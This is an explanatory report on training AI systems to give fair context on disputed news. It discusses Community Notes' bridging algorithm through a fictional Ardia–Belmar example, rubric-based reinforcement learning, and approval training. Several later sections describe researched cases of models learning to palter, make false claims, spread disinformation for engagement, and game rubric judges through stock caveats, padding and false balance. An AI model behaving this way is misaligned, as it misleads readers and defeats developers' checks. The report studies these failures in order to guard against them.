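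Suppose 100 people rate two notes on a post about Sarn. Eighty usually side with Ardia (viewpoint +1) and 20 with Belmar (viewpoint −1). The general mean is 0.25, and every rater has average leniency, scored as zero. Note A lists Belmar's past attacks on the port. Note B points out that nobody has independently established the cause.

| | Ardia's 80 supporters | Belmar's 20 supporters | Simple average | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
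|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The formula reproduces these ratings:

- **Note A, Ardia's supporters:** 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + (1 × 0.50) = 1.00
- **Note A, Belmar's supporters:** 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + (−1 × 0.50) = 0.00
- **Note B, both groups:** 0.25 + 0 + 0.50 + (±1 × 0) = 0.75

Note A has the higher average rating. But the program attributes much of its support to a shared viewpoint and gives it a helpfulness score of only 0.25, so X wouldn't show it. Note B scores 0.50 and would be shown, although nobody rated it as highly as Ardia's supporters rated Note A.

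The real program also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this works roughly like adding nine raters who saw nothing special in the note:

adjusted helpfulness = helpfulness × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Note B's score falls to about 0.46 with 100 ratings, which is still enough to pass, but with 20 ratings of the same kind it falls to about 0.34 and the note does not pass yet.

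### How many notes appear, and when

Laprevotte found that X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta built a similar system from X's published code and had shown about 6% of its notes by September 2025, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

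Visible notes are even less common on posts that people doubt. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify in January and February 2026. About 16% had received a note of any kind, and 3.3% displayed one.

The reported delays vary because researchers measure them from different moments. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes that earned helpful status did so a median of 6.2 hours, and an average of 21.7 hours, after they were written. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours from the original post. By then, most of the post's readers have already seen it. Research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that only 13.5% of the notes that would earn helpful status were in place by the time a post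 had received half its eventual attention.

Some Community Notes disappear as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were more likely to do so. A note that disappears has lost support, but it was not necessarily wrong.

Evidence on accuracy is thinner and older. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports a 2024 study in which reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 98% accurate. The result is excellent, but it covers one well-researched medical subject. In Laprevotte's newer data, randomly chosen raters gave published notes about ten "helpful" ratings for every "not helpful" one, but these ratings measure approval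 rather than accuracy.

The rules also favour one kind of context, because X displays notes that call a post misleading but never notes that confirm one. Of the doubted posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming doubted posts, but X could show none of them. Grok makes mistakes, so the true share is uncertain, but readers can clearly be wrong to doubt a post as well as to believe one. An assistant that adds only doubts would have the same bias.

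### Is agreement a good standard?

People who usually disagree can agree on something false. Suppose most people in both Ardia and Belmar distrust a minority who work in Sarn's port. Both camps could support a note blaming that minority for the explosion, even if it gave no evidence. The Oversight Board warns that shared prejudice could serve as the "bridge", especially if few members of the minority rate notes.

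Defenders reply that requiring broad support also keeps out weakly sourced and partisan notes, and that raters tend to prefer notes with trustworthy sources. The COVID-19 study supports them to some extent. A draft note from late 2025 shows both the value and the limits of this filter. It wrongly stated that footage of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

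Bridging is also least likely to produce a note where people disagree most. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted notes by keyword and found large differences between topics:

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

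Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using 1.9 million notes and political data on 13 countries. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), the rule can suppress a fact-check on a sensitive claim even when the evidence is clear.

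Some notes go unpublished because they receive too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every main requirement except the helpfulness score. About a third would have reached the required 0.40 if they had received more ratings like those they already had. He proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, across several measures, as that of earlier published notes. In a simulation on past data, this added 35,945 notes that random raters found about as helpful as those only X had published. But it also made manipulation easier in one respect, because five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

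X can treat showing no note as the cautious choice because the post appears either way, but an assistant has to answer the question, and readers draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If Belmar's supporters disliked every sentence about missile fragments, a bridging rule would exclude the most important evidence in the story. A developer should therefore use bridging to choose between wordings of a vital fact, or between optional facts, and decide whether to include the vital fact based on the evidence.

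The program learns its scale from the ratings, so the objection that it imposes American left and right on other disputes is partly mistaken. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the scale captured the main political divide in the countries they studied. But the program gives each person only one viewpoint score, and the divide it finds may not be the one that matters. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors in a country rated notes mainly by their feelings about a football star, the program would learn that divide instead.

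Even X's existing data seem to contain a second divide besides left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave every rater and note two viewpoint scores instead of one, the model predicted unseen ratings about 6% more accurately. A third score added almost nothing. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes on which left and right barely disagreed, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7% of those with the most.

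Adding a second score wouldn't by itself get more notes published, because these notes had low helpfulness scores either way. The present rule would become stricter if it required agreement across both divides, and looser if it accepted agreement across either one. A note about Sarn would first need enough raters from Ardia and Belmar. American raters would probably split along American lines, and their agreement would reveal little about what readers in those two countries consider fair.

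### Panels, published rubrics and reader choice

A mixed panel of experts can act faster than a crowd and can judge evidence that most people don't have time to read. The Oversight Board and the EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, both want Meta to combine crowds with professionals. Fact-checkers stand to benefit from that advice. Laprevotte also cites research in which small, politically balanced crowds were as accurate as professional fact-checkers, so political balance may matter as much as credentials.

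For Sarn, a developer could recruit two experts who know Ardia well, two who know Belmar and two with no tie to either. It would be better to ask them what a reader would wrongly believe if the summary left an item out, and to require a source for each answer, than to ask what would be fair, which encourages each side to accept the other's favourite fact in exchange for its own. Neither side should have a veto, because Belmar's experts could then keep the missile fragments out of the summary.

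Publishing the rubric lets outsiders find slants the panel shares. Anyone could swap the countries and see which points change, much as *Clash of Languages* reused Anthropic's published grading instructions. Publication doesn't make a rubric fair, and developers can train a model to do well on items they have seen. They could publish the general rules and the rubrics for past events, but withhold the rubrics for future tests.

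Letting readers choose their sources gives the developer less power over what counts as reliable, but it can narrow the context readers get. In the broadcasters' study, a request to prefer Georgia's GPB led Perplexity to treat the absence of a GPB article as evidence about Elon Musk's gesture. Readers may also choose outlets that never mention the other side's best evidence. An assistant could let the reader's choice guide emphasis and optional background, but include the same vital items for everyone. Someone who prefers Belmari outlets could then read more about Belmar's claim to the port, but would still learn that Ardia blames a Belmari missile and that nobody has independently established the cause.

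## How can a model be trained to supply the right context?

A developer can have a model draft summaries of past events from the articles available at the time, score them against rubrics, and reinforce those that score well. Researchers have published most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have combined them for breaking or disputed news. Training on people's approval is more common and can make a model more misleading, because people rarely notice what an answer leaves out.

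### A training loop

1. **Freeze the news.** For each past event, the developer saves the articles and official statements available at a chosen hour and removes everything later. The explosion at al-Ahli could supply one exercise set at 9 p.m. that evening and another set two days later.
2. **Write a rubric.** Experts list what a summary needed at that hour, using only the frozen documents.
3. **Write drafts.** The model searches the frozen archive and writes several summaries of the same event, typically 16.
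4. **Score them.** A model judge checks each draft against the rubric.
5. **Update the model.** Training makes the kinds of draft that scored well more likely.
6. **Test on later events.** After many rounds, the model summarises events that happened after the last one in the training set, and journalists who took no part in the training grade the results.

The events in the first step should be newer than the model's training data. A recent model has already learned what investigators said about al-Ahli, so it could use that knowledge to write a summary as of 9 p.m. that night and earn a reward for information it wouldn't have while news was actually breaking.

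The fifth step usually relies on a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each draft with the others on the same event:

advantage = (draft's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four drafts about the explosion in Sarn score 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so their advantages are −1.3, −0.6, +1.0 and +1.0. Training makes drafts like the first two less likely and drafts like the last two more likely.

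Because only differences between drafts count, an omission that every draft shares has no effect on training. If none of 16 drafts about the weather of 2024 mentions that scientists studied only 29 disasters, all 16 lose the same points and the model does not learn to mention it. The developer would first have to fine-tune the model on examples that include such facts, until at least an occasional draft includes them unprompted.

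### How much of the loop exists?

Researchers have already applied the writing, scoring and updating steps to news. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes training on almost 45,000 sets of news articles, which took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors. But the reward used topic labels, and a summary can cover the right topics and still omit that scientists studied only 29 of the 219 disasters.

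Two other projects deal more directly with context. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) trained a model to summarise one political side's arguments, covering all the main points in that side's articles and adding none that the articles don't support. This is useful for describing a competing account, but the task doesn't include judging how much weight the account deserves. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) scored science news by how many more questions readers could answer after reading it, with "I do not know" as an option. The researchers used simulated readers to select articles, then confirmed that real readers learned more from the selected articles. The questions test what readers learn from an article, but not whether it leaves them with a false impression.

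The frozen archive is the least developed part. The nearest example is X's AI system for writing Community Notes, described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The system records data about each post as it appears, so the model that chooses which posts need a note trains only on what was visible at the time. Nobody seems to have trained a summariser on articles cut off at a given hour, scored it on a rubric for missing context, and tested it on later events.

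### Why approval is a poor teacher

In ordinary preference training, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the one they like better. A second model often learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. The method works for qualities people can see, such as clarity. But someone who compares two answers about extreme weather without seeing the source might well prefer the one that leaves out the extra number.

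In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for approval affects misleading statements. They mainly used a simulated shop, where the assistant knew the products' features and customers saw only the prices. For example, a customer might want an 8K television when the cheapest one wasn't 8K. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

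| What the assistant knew | Before approval training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 88% | 98% |
| Nothing either way | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacked the feature | 12% | 68% |

The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%. A separate check of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it could still distinguish true from false but had become less likely to report what was true.

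Besides these false claims, Liang and colleagues counted paltering, or true statements that mislead. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, by 7.9% in a broader test of 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% on political prompts. It also became more harmful. On a scale where a good purchase scores up to 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1, a paltering answer lowered the customer's result by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, when it did more damage than claims without evidence.

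The figure for political prompts is the most relevant to news, and it is small. The models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, were small and are now old. They came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which the approval came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customers, instead of from people. Another model then classified which answers paltered. It matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. The experiment is good evidence that approval can teach a model to palter, but it can't show how much today's assistants do so, since their developers presumably reward accuracy as well.

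*RLHS* also tested a remedy by showing the simulated customers what they had bought before asking them to rate the assistant. Both satisfaction and the customers' actual results then improved during training, whereas with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but actual results fell below zero.

For news, a rater could read a summary, write down what they think happened, and then read the full sources before rating the summary. Those sources should include only what was available at the cutoff time, so that the model isn't rewarded for a lucky guess about what emerged later.

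Rewarding popularity has similar risks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media version, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

### Training on rubrics

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, so the reward depends less on what a reader happens to notice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method in medicine and science. A model wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer, and labelled every item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of items an answer satisfies. In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall mark, which worked somewhat better. The table compares the second version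 with other ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench.

| Training method | Score on 1,000 held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
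| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubric did slightly better than the physicians' rubric, which is encouraging for anyone who needs thousands of rubrics, but the model-written one relied on good reference answers. Those don't exist on the first evening of a breaking event, so journalists would have to supply notes on what the frozen documents establish.

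Gunjal and colleagues also found that generic items such as "the response is concise" worked worse than items written for each question. Removing the pitfall items made no difference to the score. They suggest that a model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make. Journalists who have seen many bad answers could probably write better pitfall items.

GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from learning to satisfy that judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, mark the trained model's answers every 20 training steps. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On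 science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 68% to about 46%.

Their partial remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every training step, so that no single item is always worth exploiting. With this change, the final score on science questions was near 53% instead of 46%. But all the versions peaked at 68% to 70% around step 200, so stopping there would have helped more. To do that, a developer needs a second judge to tell when the score has peaked.

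### Ratings from people who disagree

The reward could also come from a community. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using *reinforcement learning from community feedback* to train models to write notes on X. One model would predict how different types of user would rate a note. A program would combine the predictions into the helpfulness score X uses to find notes with support across viewpoints, and that score would be the reward. People would still decide which notes X displays.

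Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, expect two problems. A model may learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It may also settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest rewarding some experimentation as well.

X has since deployed a trained note writer, CN Grok, as part of its Community Writer system. CN Grok is a version of the Grok model with extra training on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe that training only in general terms, so it may differ from the proposal. In June 2026, Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status.

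That doesn't show how much the training contributed. The system also uses an ordinary Grok model with detailed instructions, takes up to three drafts from each, and passes the best through several filters. It submitted notes for only about 12% to 30% of the posts with a draft, depending on how many users had asked for a note. An assistant can't refuse to answer most questions, so it would do worse than these figures suggest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited, and add that human notes often do well on rapidly evolving topics, which include breaking news.

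An outside test found weaker results for a different AI writer. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of the AI's notes earned helpful status and 1% were rated unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4% of people's notes. A cautious style could produce this pattern, but so could the later arrival of the AI notes, which collected fewer ratings as a result.

Other developers may find the method hard to copy. X forbids the use of its interfaces or content to train foundation models, so they would probably need raters of their own. They would then have to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose supporters of Ardia and Belmar rate two summaries of the explosion in Sarn:

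| | Ardia's supporters | Belmar's supporters | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Summary B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A has the higher mean rating, and B has the higher minimum. Training on the mean would therefore teach the model to please one side greatly even if that made the other moderately less satisfied. Training on the minimum would teach it to improve whichever rating is lower. A developer could also combine the two. If the minimum makes up a share *k* of the reward and the mean makes up the rest, A scores 0.75 − 0.20*k* and B scores 0.70, so B scores higher once *k* is above a quarter.

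Using the minimum of the two sides' ratings is closer to the idea of bridging than using the mean, but it gives each side something like a veto. Suppose inspectors find missile fragments. A summary that reports them scores 0.95 with one side and 0.30 with the other, while one that omits them scores 0.60 with both. Under the minimum, the summary that omits the fragments wins by 0.60 to 0.30. Under the mean, the one that reports them wins, but only by 0.625 to 0.60. Training should therefore apply the rubric first and use the ratings only to rank summaries that contain every vital item.

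### How a model can game the reward

During training, a model can find shortcuts to a high rubric score without understanding what the rubric is for. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied rubrics that gave 90% of their weight to items that reward an answer for containing something. It is easy to list what an answer should include, but impossible to list every way it might become bloated or misleading.

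Stock caveats are probably the easiest way for a model to game the grading. It could open every answer about a recent event with "Details are still emerging" and satisfy a careless judge. The rubric should give credit only for a caveat that identifies what nobody has confirmed. A judge can test this by pasting the caveat into a summary of a different event, and should give no credit if it fits just as well. The training set also needs events whose causes investigators have established, where a caveat about the cause loses points.

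Judges make this worse when they give full credit for half of what an item requires, which accounted for about a third of the wrongly awarded credit in the same study. A judge might give full marks for "14 dead" when the item also requires the summary to say that Ardia runs the hospital. Splitting the item in two makes the missing half visible. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair weak rubrics before training starts, which would give the model fewer chances to earn undeserved credit.

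A model can learn to pad its answers even when a strong judge grades them during training. After such training, three leading models that were given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Developers should limit length and also ask people who haven't seen the rubric to choose between summaries from before and after training.

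A model can also learn to present two sides whatever the evidence. If most training events involve an unresolved dispute, adding a rival account nearly always earns points. To prevent this, the developer should include settled disputes, such as who shelled the monastery in Kyiv, and penalise a summary that treats Russia's accusation against Ukraine as equally supported. The developer should then measure how often the model presents two accounts as equal in settled and unresolved disputes. If the share rises for both, the model has not learned to weigh evidence.

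The judge's own slant is harder to spot, because the scores look normal. Suppose two drafts are equally good, but the judge slightly favors Ardia's version of events and scores the draft closer to it 0.81 and the other 0.80. If these are the only drafts, dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one draft were excellent and the other terrible. Over thousands of events, training could turn the judge's slight preference into a strong one in the model.

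In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge and observe when the model in training begins to exploit them. A developer could similarly plant a mild preference for Ardia to test whether its own monitoring would catch it. Before training, the judge should also pass the mirrored test, in which the two countries swap roles, and the trained model should pass it afterwards. Using judges from several companies helps, but they may share a slant, so experts who know each side should still check a sample.

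### Cheaper methods

Training is slow to set up and easy to get wrong, so a developer should first find out which step loses the context. If the search never finds the right article, the developer should improve retrieval, which caused most of the errors in the test of six chatbots on BBC news. Without changing the model, the developer can have the assistant search in the language of the place where the event happened, or search again when every result traces back to one ministry. But better retrieval wouldn't have fixed ChatGPT's climate answer, because the cited article already contained the 29.

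A written instruction takes almost no effort to add and works best when it names a specific task, such as working out why sources disagree before answering. A general request to think first may not help. In Liang and colleagues' tests, asking models to reason before answering increased paltering, by 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

A badly chosen instruction can also introduce a slant. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system that writes one summary for a position and one against it, then merges them under an instruction to represent both sides equally. Equal representation may suit a debate about values, but it can produce false balance on a factual question.

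A second model can review the draft before the user sees it. This works best if the reviewer can name the missing fact, as in the study of misleading headlines. The reviewer could also keep a record of past mistakes. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes a program for writing health notes that uses stored corrections to guide how it searches and handles uncertainty, but never as evidence. The program can also decline to write a note when the evidence is too thin.

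Ri's study of political summaries compares these methods with training most directly. When a small Llama model criticised and revised its own drafts, or several copies of it debated, the summaries were little better than those from a plain request. Having the model write nine drafts and another model choose the best worked better. Training the model to prefer the drafts that scored well worked better still, especially at keeping out claims the articles didn't support. The result may not hold for today's much stronger models, which are probably better at revising their own work.

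Choosing among nine drafts multiplies the computing needed for every answer and makes the user wait. With training, the developer does most of that computing once, in advance. So a developer can sensibly start by improving the search, then add a specific instruction, and then try a reviewer or a choice among several drafts. If journalists and test readers agree that the chosen drafts are better, the developer can train the model on those choices. If they don't, training on the reviewer's scores would only teach the model the reviewer's mistakes.
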